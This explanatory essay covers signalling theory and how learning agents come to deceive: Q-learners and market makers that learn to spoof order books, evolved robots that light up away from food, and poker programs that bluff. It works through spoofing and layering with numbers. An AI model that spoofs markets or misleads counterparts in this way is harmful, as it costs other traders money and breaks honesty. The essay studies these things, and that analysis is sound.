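# Whether AI agents learn to deceive through signals that other agents read as costly

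## What makes a signal costly, and how an order book carries one

A signal is an action from which other agents, called observers, infer something they cannot see for themselves and then act on it. It is a costly signal when observers take it as evidence because someone without the quality or knowledge it suggests would lose too much by taking that action. A university degree or a peacock's tail can work this way. A large offer to buy shares also works this way, because whoever makes it may have to buy them, so other traders suspect that the bidder knows something or badly wants the shares. A trader who withdraws the offer in time can profit from that suspicion without buying anything.

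People spoof on purpose. In September 2020, US regulators fined JP Morgan Chase $920 million for eight years of spoofing in the markets for precious metals and Treasury bills (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021, *Spoofing in Equilibrium*). It is much less obvious whether software that learns by trial and error would learn to do the same if nobody designed it to mislead. That depends on what the signal actually costs its sender and why observers keep believing it.

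### The price of pretending

The economist Michael Spence worked out the basic logic for hiring in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant is. In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2, regardless of education. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2, counting effort as well as money.

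Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least y\* and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who studies up to y\* ends up with 2 − y\*, compared with 1 for not studying, and so doesn't study if y\* is above 1. A more productive worker who studies up to y\* ends up with 2 − y\*/2, and so studies if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. A signal separates honest from dishonest senders when sending it costs dishonest senders more than being believed is worth to them, and costs honest senders less than it is worth to them.

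If the threshold is 0.8, education no longer sorts workers by productivity. Less productive workers now pay 0.8 to gain 1, so everybody studies, and the employer pays 2 for workers whose average productivity is lower than that. The employer finds this out after hiring them. Spence calls beliefs self-confirming when the results they produce do not contradict them. A first answer to why observers believe a signal is therefore that nothing in their experience so far counts against it. Spence also remarks that workers need not think of themselves as signalling, since they study because the gain exceeds the cost. A program could likewise send a signal because it is rewarded for doing so, without representing it as a signal.

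Zahavi (1975), in *Mate Selection*, reached a similar idea from animal behaviour. A peacock's long, bright tail makes him easier for predators to see and catch, so a male that survives with one has passed a test. Zahavi called such a trait a handicap and argued that it prevents bluffing, because a low-quality animal could not survive with it.

Biologists have since disputed the claim that honesty requires waste. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, call it erroneous. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show mathematically that an honest signal can be stable even if sending it costs nothing or benefits the sender. Spence's example already allows for this. If the productive workers enjoyed studying, so that their cost fell below zero, education would sort workers just as well, provided that it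 still cost the others more than 1. A signal's reliability therefore depends on what it would cost a pretender, and the cost to honest senders is a poor measure of that.

### Messages that cost nothing

Cheap talk is a message that costs its sender nothing, whether true or false, but it can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a job applicant, Sally, who would be bored in an easy job if she is able and miserable in a hard one if she is not. The employer can believe her when she says which she is, because a lie would put her in the wrong job. If the hard job pays so well that Sally wants it either way, her claim to be able carries no information.

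Most situations fall between the two, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed that middle ground. They found that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can be believed only when speaking vaguely, and that closer interests allow more precise messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a version with easy arithmetic. The sender knows a number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver tries to guess it. The sender wants the guess to be too high by some amount b, say 0.1. Precise reports fail because the sender would inflate them and the receiver would expect this. The sender can still credibly report "low" for numbers under 0.3 and "high" for the rest. The receiver then guesses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 would like a guess of 0.4, which is equally far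 from both, and every sender below that point does better with an honest "low". The dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b, so once b reaches 1/4, no numbers are left for "low" to describe and the sender's messages tell the receiver nothing useful.

Cheap-talk games, in which messages are free and non-binding, always have a "babbling" equilibrium, where the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, says anything. Someone who wants to sell shares is close to the case where talk can convey nothing, since they want others to value the shares highly whatever the truth. Their announcement that demand is strong should not change anyone's estimate of the shares' value. An order to buy is different because somebody might accept it, and the trader would then have to buy the shares.

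### A small order book

Exchanges take two main kinds of order. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price, and it waits until someone accepts it or the sender cancels it. A market order buys or sells immediately at the best available price. The order book lists all the waiting limit orders. Here is an invented order book, with prices in dollars.

| Price | Shares waiting to buy | Shares waiting to sell |
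|---|---|---|
| 10.04 | | 1,000 |
| 10.03 | | 2,000 |
| 10.02 | | 2,000 |
| 10.00 | 2,000 | |
| 9.99 | 2,000 | |
| 9.98 | 1,000 | |

Many traders look at the order-book imbalance, which is the volume waiting to buy minus the volume waiting to sell, divided by their sum. With 5,000 shares on each side, the imbalance is zero.

A trader, Ana, is offering 1,000 shares at 10.02. They make up half of the shares on offer at that price, and she is last in the queue. She could sell immediately with a market order, but only at 10.00. Instead she enters a limit order to buy 15,000 shares at 9.99. The volume waiting to buy is now 20,000 against 5,000 to sell, and the imbalance rises to 0.6. Other traders see this, expect the price to rise, and hurry to buy at 10.02. Once they have bought Ana's shares, she cancels her buy order. She has earned two cents more per share than she would have with a market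 order, or 20 dollars in total.

This is spoofing, which means placing orders that mislead others about supply or demand in order to trade on the other side. US law defines it by the intent to cancel the orders before execution. Ana could also have entered three buy orders of 5,000 shares each, at 9.99, 9.98 and 9.97. The imbalance would still be 0.6, but the demand would look as if it came from several buyers. Stacking orders at different prices is called layering. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang, in *Spoofing and price manipulation in order-driven markets*, model a seller in Ana's position. In their model, too, the false orders tilt the imbalance, which makes market orders to buy arrive faster.

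What did the 15,000-share order cost her? She paid nothing to enter it. Her risk was that someone would sell her the shares. Roughly, then,

expected cost = fill probability × expected loss if filled,

where the fill probability is the chance that the order executes during the time it is in the book. The loss can be substantial, because big sellers tend to turn up when there is bad news. Suppose that whenever a seller does hit Ana's order, the shares turn out to be worth 9.97. She then loses two cents on each of 15,000 shares, or 300 dollars. If she leaves the order in place for an hour and the fill probability over that hour is 30%, the expected cost is 90 dollars and the trick isn't worth 20. If she cancels after a few seconds and the fill probability is 1%, the expected cost is 3 dollars. She breaks even at one chance in fifteen.

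Where spoofing is illegal, the expected fine adds to its cost. In Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang's model, the seller spoofs less as the expected fine grows and stops altogether when the fine is large.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a spoofer who keeps a large buy order one price step below the best genuine bid, so that any seller meets the genuine bid first. When that bid disappears, the spoofer moves the false order down before anyone else can act, so the probability of a fill is exactly zero. Real traders are not infinitely fast, so this is a limiting case, but it shows that faster cancellation lowers the chance of a fill.

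A sincere buyer who enters the same order wants the shares, so a fill is welcome and the order costs that buyer less than nothing. The biologists' correction shows that this alone wouldn't make the signal unreliable. It becomes unreliable because Ana's own cost drops from 90 dollars to 3 while the 15,000 shares look the same on everyone's screen. Other traders see the size and price but not how long she means to leave the order there, so they may keep treating it as the commitment it would be if it stayed.

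### Why traders don't simply stop believing

Experienced traders know that spoofing exists, but Williams and Skrzypacz explain why they should discount cancelled orders rather than ignore them. In their model, some traders cancel for innocent reasons, such as a sudden change in how much cash they need. A market maker (a trader who offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices) cannot tell these cancellations from a spoofer's. The sincere orders among them still carry information about what the asset is worth.

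A made-up example shows the size of the discount. Suppose a sincere buy order, later cancelled, justifies raising one's estimate of the price by two cents, while a spoofed one justifies lowering it by two cents, because the spoofer is really a seller. If one in five cancelled orders is a spoof, a cancelled buy order still justifies raising the estimate by 1.2 cents. Spoofers profit from that increase. It shrinks as more of them arrive, and in the model their number settles where the gain from spoofing equals the expected penalty. If nobody cancelled sincere orders, cancelled orders would not change anyone's estimate and spoofing would earn nothing.

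So observers can be perfectly rational, know the odds, and still be misled. To keep the mathematics manageable, the model has traders place and cancel market orders, so a spoofer who cancels never suffers a trading loss. The model therefore explains well why observers believe the spoofer, but it explains little about fill risk.

Traders also get worse feedback than the employer in Spence's job market, who eventually learns what each worker was worth. A trader who bought at 10.02 because of Ana's order sees the price slip back and cannot easily tell whether the order was a spoof, its owner changed her mind, or the trade was just unlucky.

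### Three ways to break the condition

The separating condition holds when sending the signal costs a pretender more than the pretender would gain from being believed. Observers can misjudge the cost or the gain, or the signal may cost nothing to send.

Ana's order is a signal that costs less than observers think, because they judge its cost by the order's size while she controls the risk by cancelling. A bluff in poker is similar, though the bluffer's chips really are at stake.

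With other signals, the sender loses real money but recovers it elsewhere or later. Suppose Ben buys all 5,000 shares on offer in the original book for 50,140 dollars, pushing the last traded price up to 10.04. If he then sells everything back to the buyers in the table, he receives 49,960 dollars, a real loss of 180 dollars. But Ben also holds a contract that pays him 100 dollars for every cent by which the last traded price at noon exceeds 10.01. If he buys just before noon and sells just after, the contract pays him 300 dollars and he is 120 dollars ahead. Trade-based manipulation means moving a price through real purchases or sales in order to profit from the move elsewhere or later. Observers who reason that nobody would throw away 180 dollars are right about the loss but have missed the gain from the contract. The gain can also come later in the same market. Williams and Skrzypacz cite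 earlier models in which informed traders begin by trading against their own information, at a loss, and recover the loss over later rounds.

Other signals are free, such as a post recommending a share. No cost deters the sender from lying, so receivers need another reason to believe the message, usually that they share the sender's interests or that the sender's past messages were mostly true. A sender with such a record can continue to deceive receivers as long as its false messages stay rare enough.

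### How a program could stumble on it

Reinforcement learning is training in which an agent tries actions and comes to prefer those that bring more reward. Q-learning is a simple form of it. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q, for each pair of situation and action: its current estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action there and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects the number it has just used:

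new Q = old Q + α × (reward + best Q in the next situation − old Q).

The learning rate α sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. Most versions also shrink future rewards slightly. The best Q in the next situation is the important term because it can give an action credit for what it makes possible later.

Suppose such a program faces Ana's problem. Its reward is the number of dollars it earns above what an immediate sale at 10.00 would bring. Every entry starts at zero, α is one half, and we ignore the small risk of a fill. At some point, exploring at random, the program enters a large buy order, which earns no reward. The book is now buy-heavy. The program waits for a buyer and sells at 10.02, for a reward of 20. The entry for "wait, when the book is buy-heavy" rises to 10, while the entry for "enter a large buy order, when the book is balanced" is still zero.

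The second time the agent places the buy order, it reaches a situation whose best entry is 10, so the entry for placing the order rises to 5. That entry rises to 10 the third time and approaches 20 with repetition. Through a separate entry for the moment after the sale, the agent also learns to cancel the buy order rather than leave it in the book, where it would sooner or later lose money.

Honest traders enter orders, wait and cancel all day. The learning rule rewards these actions as a sequence, and nothing in the table represents what other traders believe. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas derive conditions under which a learning market maker will end up spoofing, and they find two ordinary reasons for it. Spoofing brings the program's stock of shares back towards its target level, and it raises the chance of both buying and selling through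 limit orders.

A program finds the sequence only if it tries the opening move often enough and the other traders react.

### Does a table of numbers deceive?

Philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. Taken literally, this definition means the table cannot deceive, because it contains only numbers and has no beliefs or intentions.

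*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the structure of that account but defines each part by behaviour, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions. An agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false. It intends an outcome if that outcome makes its policy worth choosing, meaning that it would be content with some other policy if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. A sender deceives a target if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target has a false belief, and the sender does not share that belief.

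Sahbane and colleagues use a small war game in which a defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the defender knows which. A weak defender would rather retreat, and it loses 1 point by standing firm but gains 2 if it is not attacked. The separating condition therefore fails, and weak defenders stand firm too. The opponent wants to attack only weak defenders, so at those odds it sensibly holds back whenever the defender stands firm. A defender trained by simple reinforcement learning learned this policy. In a second game, the sender reports a number on which the target bets, and one time in ten the sender would gain more from a wrong bet. The trained sender learned to misreport on those occasions, and the target's best response was still to follow its reports. The games show that deception can appear without any instruction to deceive, but they show little about how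 readily agents would learn it in a real market, because both games are tiny, the target's behaviour is fixed, and the best policy is easy to find on paper.

By this behavioural standard, Ana's program probably deceives. It intends the buyers' purchases, because if they were certain to buy anyway, the false order would bring only the risk of being filled, and the program would learn not to place it. The buyers act as though there were real demand for 15,000 more shares. The program does not hold that belief, because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether the demand exists.

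A second family of definitions is based on function rather than intention. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception as regularly behaving in ways that tend to create false beliefs, as a result of optimising for something other than truth. For markets, a useful version of this definition also requires that the sender gain by causing the false belief. An investor who places a large order, then cancels it after hearing some news, has also misled people but gained nothing by doing so. The program's buy order is profitable only because others misread it, so it is deceptive under this definition, regardless of whether the program has a mind.

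The two approaches give different results once training stops. Sahbane and colleagues count as agents only systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A program that is still learning meets this definition, but a frozen copy of its table does not, because it would keep entering large buy orders even if other traders stopped reacting to them. The frozen copy still deceives by function as long as traders react, but the intention, if there was one, belonged to the training process that produced it.

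## Robots that signal food and poker programs that bluff

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) reported in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* that simulated robots had evolved to mislead one another with a light they could switch on without penalty. The researchers placed groups of ten robots in a square arena three metres wide, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot had a ring of blue lights that the other robots' cameras could detect.

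The robots' behavior evolved over generations, and individual robots did not learn during their lives. A small neural network used each robot's camera and floor-sensor readings to set the speeds of its two tracks and control whether it lit up. Thirty genes, random at first, fixed the network's connections. After ten one-minute trials, the researchers selected a fifth of the thousand robots and recombined and mutated their genes to produce the next thousand. They repeated this for 500 generations and ran the whole experiment 20 times. Unlike Q-learning, this kind of evolution keeps or discards whole sets of genes according to total scores.

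The researchers varied whether a group consisted of clones or unrelated robots, and whether they selected the best individuals or the best groups. When they selected groups of clones, the robots evolved useful signals. In 12 of the 20 runs, the robots lit up near the food and drove towards blue light. In the other eight, they tended to light up near the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Useful signals also evolved among clones selected individually and among unrelated robots selected by group.

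Unrelated robots selected individually, by contrast, tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs, and in 17 of those runs the other robots still drove towards the light. These groups scored worse than groups whose lights the researchers had disabled.

The reason is probably that only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food. A robot that lit up there attracted rivals that could push it away. Lighting up elsewhere carried no such penalty and might draw rivals away from the food. Honest signals therefore carried a greater penalty than deceptive ones, the reverse of what the separating condition requires. The light was cheap talk, and clones could rely on it because they shared an interest in feeding one another.

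### How the light came to mean food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) investigated why a robot would follow a rival's light, using unrelated robots selected individually. They first forced every robot to flash at random half of the time. As the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, their lights gathered there too. After generation 2, blue light was significantly more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots were reliably attracted to the light. Following it made sense because many lights together usually meant that robots were feeding there. Biologists call such accidental information a cue.

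The researchers measured how much the light revealed. They divided a robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded the share of time p that the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. The uncertainty about the food's direction is then H = −Σ p log p, and the information index is

I = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H_max is the uncertainty when all four quarters are equally likely. The index is 0 if the light reveals nothing about the food's direction and 1 if it reveals it perfectly.

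In a second experiment, the use of the light could also evolve. Information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16 and then fell sharply, because robots that lit up at the food attracted competitors and left fewer descendants. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

Yet the information never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback between signalling and response. When followers respond strongly, a robot that lights up at the food loses feeding time, and selection removes its genes. Once followers respond weakly, the same mistake loses it little feeding time, so mutations that cause it survive. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% lit up for more than half of their time there.

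Blue light can remain a useful cue to food even when the robots feeding there are rarely lit. Suppose eight robots are feeding, each lit a tenth of the time, while two others roam the arena, each lit half the time. On average, there is 0.8 of a light on the small disc under the food and one light spread over the rest of the arena, so blue light is still most concentrated at the food.

The 2007 experiment had suggested instead that the attraction to blue light was left over from early generations, when the light was a better guide. The attraction did weaken over the last 200 generations, but the later experiment shows that some of it can last because the light remains slightly informative. The later experiment also shows that much of the behaviour was concealment, with robots going dark while feeding. Only robots that lit up away from food sent a false signal. Floreano and colleagues suggest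 that these robots were luring rivals away. The groups' lower scores are consistent with that explanation, but the researchers do not report how much an individual robot gained from each false light.

### A bet that costs a chip

Poker players signal with bets, which put their money at risk. Harold Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950) reduces poker to a game small enough to solve completely. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, Clara and Dan, each put an ante of one chip into the pot and take one card. Clara then either bets one more chip or checks, which means passing without betting. If she bets, Dan can fold and lose his ante, or call by matching her chip, in which case the higher card wins. If she checks, Dan can bet, and Clara must then call or fold. If both check, the higher card wins the antes.

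Clara has many equally good strategies. She can bet the jack with any probability a from 0 to 1/3, as long as she bets the king with probability 3a and always checks the queen. If Dan bets after she checks a queen, she should call with probability a + 1/3. Betting the jack is a bluff, because the jack cannot win if Dan calls.

Suppose Clara bets and Dan holds the queen. She has the jack or the king, and the deal makes both equally likely. The share of bluffs among her bets is therefore a/(a + 3a), or one quarter, whichever a she has chosen. The pot now holds three chips and calling costs Dan one, so his average gain from calling rather than folding is

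¼ × 3 − ¾ × 1 = 0.

Dan would do better by always calling with the queen if Clara bluffed more often, and by always folding it if she bluffed less often.

Dan's best strategy is to call with the queen one time in three, which makes Clara indifferent as well. If she checks the jack, she loses her ante. If she bets it, Dan always calls with the king, which he holds half the time, and calls with the queen a third of the time, so he folds in one case out of three. When he folds, Clara ends up two chips better off than if she had checked. In the other two cases she loses an extra chip. Her average gain from betting is ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1, which is again zero. The cost of pretending equals the gain, so the bet is on the boundary of the separating condition.

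Dan can know all these frequencies and still fold the queen two times out of three when facing a bet that is a bluff one time in four. This isn't a mistake, because three quarters of the bets are made with the king, and calling every bet would gain him nothing.

The larger the bet, the larger the share of bets that can be bluffs before calling becomes profitable. If the pot holds P chips before a bet of B, a caller who can beat only a bluff breaks even when the bluffing share is B/(P + 2B). That is a quarter in Kuhn's game, a third for a bet as large as the pot, and nearly half for a bet ten times the pot. A bigger bet costs a caught bluffer more, but the opponent must also risk more to find out whether it is a bluff.

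In Kuhn's game, however, bluffing disappears once the bet reaches twice the ante. When a player bluffs with the jack, the opponent holds the king half of the time and always calls with it. Even if the opponent always folded the queen, the bluffer would gain two chips half of the time and lose at least two the other half. Large bluffs work better when the opponent rarely holds an unbeatable hand. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017, often bet far more than the pot. In recollections reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus co-developer Noam Brown described how professionals with the second-best possible hand thought for five minutes about whether to call.

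### Regret instead of instructions

Kuhn found his frequencies by algebra, but programs can find similar ones by playing against themselves with a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. After each practice hand, the program calculates, for each of one player's decisions, how much more or less each alternative action would have earned against the opponents' current strategy. It adds this difference to a running total for that action, called its regret, and then chooses actions with higher regret more often.

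Suppose that early in practice Clara bets the jack as often as the king. Half of her bets are bluffs, so Dan gains one chip on average by calling with the queen, and his regret leads him to call more often. Once he always calls, a bluff loses Clara one chip more than checking, so she bluffs less. Nearly every bet then comes from a king, so Dan does better to fold. When he always folds the queen, a bluff earns Clara half a chip more than checking, so she bluffs more again. The two strategies keep changing in response to each other, without anyone telling the program what a bluff is. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the strategies' averages over all rounds converge to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

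The program Pluribus applied this approach to six-player poker in 2019. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm report that it started from random play, with no human games to imitate. It computed its basic strategy in eight days on a single server, for about $144 at cloud prices. During a game, it worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before choosing an action for its actual hand. This matters for bluffing because a bet's credibility depends on all the hands the player would have made it with. The guarantee of reaching an equilibrium doesn't extend to six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results. Over 10,000 hands against changing groups of five professionals, it won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet).

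### Other learners, and the trouble with counting bluffs

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also produce bluffing. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025), in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, trained a regret-minimising program against a deep Q-network, a Q-learner with a neural network in place of the table. The two played 100,000 practice games of a small poker variant and then 100,000 more for evaluation. Both raised with weak hands, although nobody had taught either to bluff. The regret minimiser bluffed more often, but each program folded to about the same share of the other's bluffs, between 34% and 39%.

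A raise with a weak hand might simply be bad play, though. *Poker Arena* (2026), a test of language models, notes that its records of actions cannot distinguish a strategic bluff from accidental aggression, so its scoring also uses a second language model to judge the player's written reasoning. A Q-network writes no reasoning, so Začiragić and colleagues added a stricter behavioural test. It counts a raise as a bluff only if the hand is weaker than those the program usually raises with and if raising earns more than checking or calling. Bluffs were rarer by this test but still common. The programs had not finished converging, so their exact bluffing rates are weak evidence about equilibrium play.

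Programs can also learn to bluff more than experienced players consider sensible. In Liar's Poker, players hold hidden digits and bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. A bidder whom everyone challenges may rebid once, but must pay every opponent if the final bid is wrong. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly by self-play and set it against two elite human players at a time. Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, compared with about 8% for each human, and tended to use the rebid to bluff. It won 54 of 100 hands, too few to show that it was better than the humans. In two-player games, it won 60% of 1,000 hands against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, two OpenAI models that, unlike Dan, generally assumed their opponent wasn't bluffing.

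### When the game is not zero-sum

Dan's decision to fold depends only on his own gains and losses, so the same reasoning works when Clara's gain is not his loss. An observer should act on a signal whenever

share of true signals × gain from acting on a true one > share of false signals × loss from acting on a false one.

The robots' leftover attraction to blue light fits this, and so does the equilibrium account of spoofing, where sincere orders that are later cancelled correspond to the kings. But the one-quarter figure doesn't carry over, and neither does any assurance that learning will settle on a particular rate.

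Interests can also align closely enough to make lying pointless. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) used the same self-play techniques for two games in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. One was a short version of Stratego, a war game with concealed pieces in which good players bluff, and the other was Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Their programs beat top human players at this version of Stratego and set new records at Hanabi. A Hanabi player has no reason to mislead a teammate, just as a cloned robot had no reason to mislead another clone. Learning by trial and error pushes agents towards deception only where deceiving someone benefits them.

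Bluffing and the robots' signalling also affect the group's total differently. In poker, a bluff moves chips from one player to another and leaves the total unchanged. The unrelated robots' signalling lowered the total, since they scored less as a group than robots without lights. They would all have done better without this signalling, but a single robot that ignored the lights would still have missed a slightly useful clue.

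*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents who are much easier to exploit than Dan because they assume that a player's past frequencies predict the next move. The paper defines deception as behaving one way to shape expectations and then switching, as a pool shark does by losing low-stakes games before playing for serious money. Equilibrium bluffing doesn't count as deception under this definition, because a player could announce the bluffing frequencies in advance and lose nothing.

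In one of their games, two players choose sides, and the observer wins a point for matching the deceiver and loses one for failing to match. The observer can also sit out for a tiny reward. A deceiver who announces a fair coin toss each round earns nothing, but one who alternates sides wins a point every second round. The observer never detects the pattern because it looks only at how often each side has been played, not at the order. When the counts are level, it sits out. When one side is ahead, it bets on that side and the deceiver plays the other. In other games, the gain from this kind of deception can be arbitrarily large, or it can be zero, for instance when the observer has one action that is best whatever the other player does.

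Unlike Dan, whose trust lasts because it is accurate on average, this observer keeps trusting because its learning rule cannot represent the pattern that makes its trust mistaken. A trader who has learned from past data that a buy-heavy order book tends to precede a price rise could be in either position, depending on whether the data already include the spoofer's behaviour.

Poker players also can't withdraw a bet the way traders can cancel an unfilled order. If Clara could take her chip back whenever Dan moved to call, as a fast spoofer cancels an order, betting the jack would never cost her more than checking it.

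## Simulated traders who learn from the order book

A spoofer can cancel its order, but it profits only if other traders change their prices when they see the order. They could protect themselves completely by ignoring the order book. To find out whether they would, Wang and Wellman simulated a market in which traders choose between learning from the book and ignoring it, then added a spoofer. They extended the model in 2021 with Christopher Hoang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik.

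### Two kinds of trader

The simulated market trades one security for 10,000 time steps. Each unit held at the end pays a common value, the same for everybody. It starts at 100,000 ticks (a tick is the smallest price step) and changes at every step:

r_t = κ r̄ + (1 − κ) r_{t−1} + u_t.

Here r̄ is the long-run mean of 100,000, u_t is a random shock, and κ = 0.05 is the share of any gap from the mean that closes in one step. Each trader also has private values, the extra amounts that units are worth to that trader alone, for instance because they bring the trader closer to a desired holding. Each additional unit adds less private value than the one before. Because private values differ, both sides can gain from a trade, and the traders' combined gains are the market's surplus.

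The simulation has 28 or 65 ordinary traders. Each arrives about once every 200 steps, gets a noisy reading of the common value, cancels any old order and places a new one for one unit. The new order is equally likely to be a buy or a sell.

Zero-intelligence traders work out what a unit is worth to them and demand a random profit. One who values a unit at 100,300 and demands a profit between 0 and 500 will bid between 99,800 and 100,300. Some versions accept the best standing offer if it gives them enough of that profit, but none infers anything from the other orders.

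Traders who use heuristic belief learning also estimate, from recent orders, how likely sellers are to accept each price. For a buyer considering a bid of P, the estimate is

f(P) = (TB + A) / (TB + A + RB),

where TB is the number of remembered bids at P or lower that led to a trade, A is the number of offers to sell at P or lower, and RB is the number of bids at P or higher that failed. If a lower bid succeeded, P would probably have succeeded too, and if a higher bid failed, P would have failed. The buyer then picks the price that maximises (v − P) × f(P), where v is what the unit is worth to them. Sellers use a mirror-image formula.

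In an invented example, a buyer values a unit at 104 and is choosing between bids of 97 and 100. TB + A is 6 at 97 and 9 at 100, while RB is 4 at 97 and 1 at 100. The chance of success is therefore 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6 for the low bid and 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 for the high one. The buyer bids 97 because the expected gain is 7 × 0.6 = 4.2, compared with 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 for a bid of 100.

Now a spoofer enters an order for 200 units at 99, just behind the best bid of 100. Each waiting unit counts as a fraction of a failure, rising to one full failure after 200 steps, so after 20 steps the 200 units count as 20 failures. The estimated chance that a bid of 97 will trade drops to 6/30, or 0.2, and its expected gain drops to 1.4. The estimate for a bid of 100 doesn't change because the spoofer's order is at a lower price, so the buyer now bids 100.

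In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues trace the rise in bids to this inflated count of failures. To the buyer, the 200 units look like 200 buyers who offered 99 and found no seller. The order doesn't raise the buyer's estimate of the security's common value, which comes from the buyer's own readings. The spoofer needs the order to stay unfilled so that it costs nothing, and the learners raise their bids because it stays unfilled. The learners' formula has no term for what an order could have cost its sender.

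### Letting the traders choose

The researchers used empirical game-theoretic analysis, a method for finding strategies that traders would have no reason to abandon. If they had simply filled the market with learners, the spoofer's success would have proved little.

1. The researchers list the available strategies. Here there were seven zero-intelligence versions, which demand different profits, and four learning versions, which remember the orders from the last two, three, five or eight trades.
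2. They assign strategies to the traders, simulate the market thousands of times and record the average payoff of each strategy. They repeat this for many different assignments.
3. They look for a mix of strategies from which no single trader would gain by switching. They begin with everyone using the same strategy and add any alternative that pays better.
4. They test each candidate mix against all the strategies left out. A mix that survives is an approximate equilibrium.

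Twenty-eight traders can be divided among eleven strategies in more than 470 million ways, so the researchers approximated the game with four players, which reduces the number to 1,001. To find out what one trader earns from a strategy, they simulated that trader alongside 27 others in three groups of nine, with each group using the strategy of one of the other three players. A market can have several equilibria, and the ones found this way are provisional because a strategy outside the eleven might beat them.

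The researchers repeated the analysis for small, medium and large shocks to the common value, and for low, medium and high noise in the traders' readings of it. The table shows the equilibrium share of learners among 65 traders, or the range of shares where the researchers found more than one equilibrium.

| Shocks | Noise | Learners without a spoofer | Learners with a spoofer |
|---|---|---|---|
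| Small | Low | 71–95% | 70% |
| Small | Medium | 79–83% | 80% |
| Small | High | 94% | 74–80% |
| Medium | Low | 57% | 41–50% |
| Medium | Medium | 56% | 52% |
| Medium | High | 86% | 75–76% |
| Large | Low | 37% | 0% or 29% |
| Large | Medium | 32–37% | 0% |
| Large | High | 89% | 71% |

Learning from the order book is most common when traders' own readings are poor and past prices predict future ones well. In the market with 28 traders, the book contains fewer orders to learn from. Between 88% and 100% of traders there still learned when shocks were small, but none did when shocks were large and noise was low or medium.

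Learners usually help the whole market. When Wang and Wellman removed the learning strategies, trades generally happened further from the security's estimated value, so prices revealed less about it. Surplus fell too, except in 65-trader markets with very noisy readings and small or large shocks, where it rose slightly. In the 28-trader market with small shocks and low noise, traders achieved about 99% of the maximum possible surplus when they could learn and 92% when they could not. Without learning, nearly all of them held out for a profit of 250 to 500 ticks per unit, which probably prevented some worthwhile trades.

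### What the spoofer changes

The spoofer is hand-coded and fast enough that its order never fills. It enters the 200-unit buy order at step 1,000. With 28 traders, the book holds about 12 units on each side, so the false order raises the order-book imbalance from zero to about 0.9.

Wang and Wellman first kept everyone's strategy fixed and ran each simulation twice, with and without the spoofer. The traders arrived at the same times with the same values and readings in both runs, so any difference came from the spoofer's false order. Prices rose in every environment that had learners. The learners' combined surplus fell by an average of 184 in the smaller market and 238 in the larger one. The zero-intelligence traders gained 19 and 40, because some of them sold to learners who bid too much. In markets with a majority of learners, the price rise tended to grow over time because the learners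 took one another's higher bids as confirmation. In markets where most traders ignored the book, their unchanged bids pulled prices back.

The spoofer gained little. In a separate test, it bought one unit cheaply, then either spoofed or waited for 1,000 steps before selling. Spoofing raised its average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. A gain of about four ticks is worthwhile only because the false order is free. If a seller filled all 200 units and the spoofer lost one tick on each, the loss would cancel the gains from more than forty successful attempts.

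The researchers then let the ordinary traders choose their strategies again, taking the spoofer into account. As the table shows, learning usually became less common but survived in most environments. Surplus usually fell slightly, but in the 28-trader market with small shocks and low noise it was still about 98% of the maximum, compared with 92% without learning.

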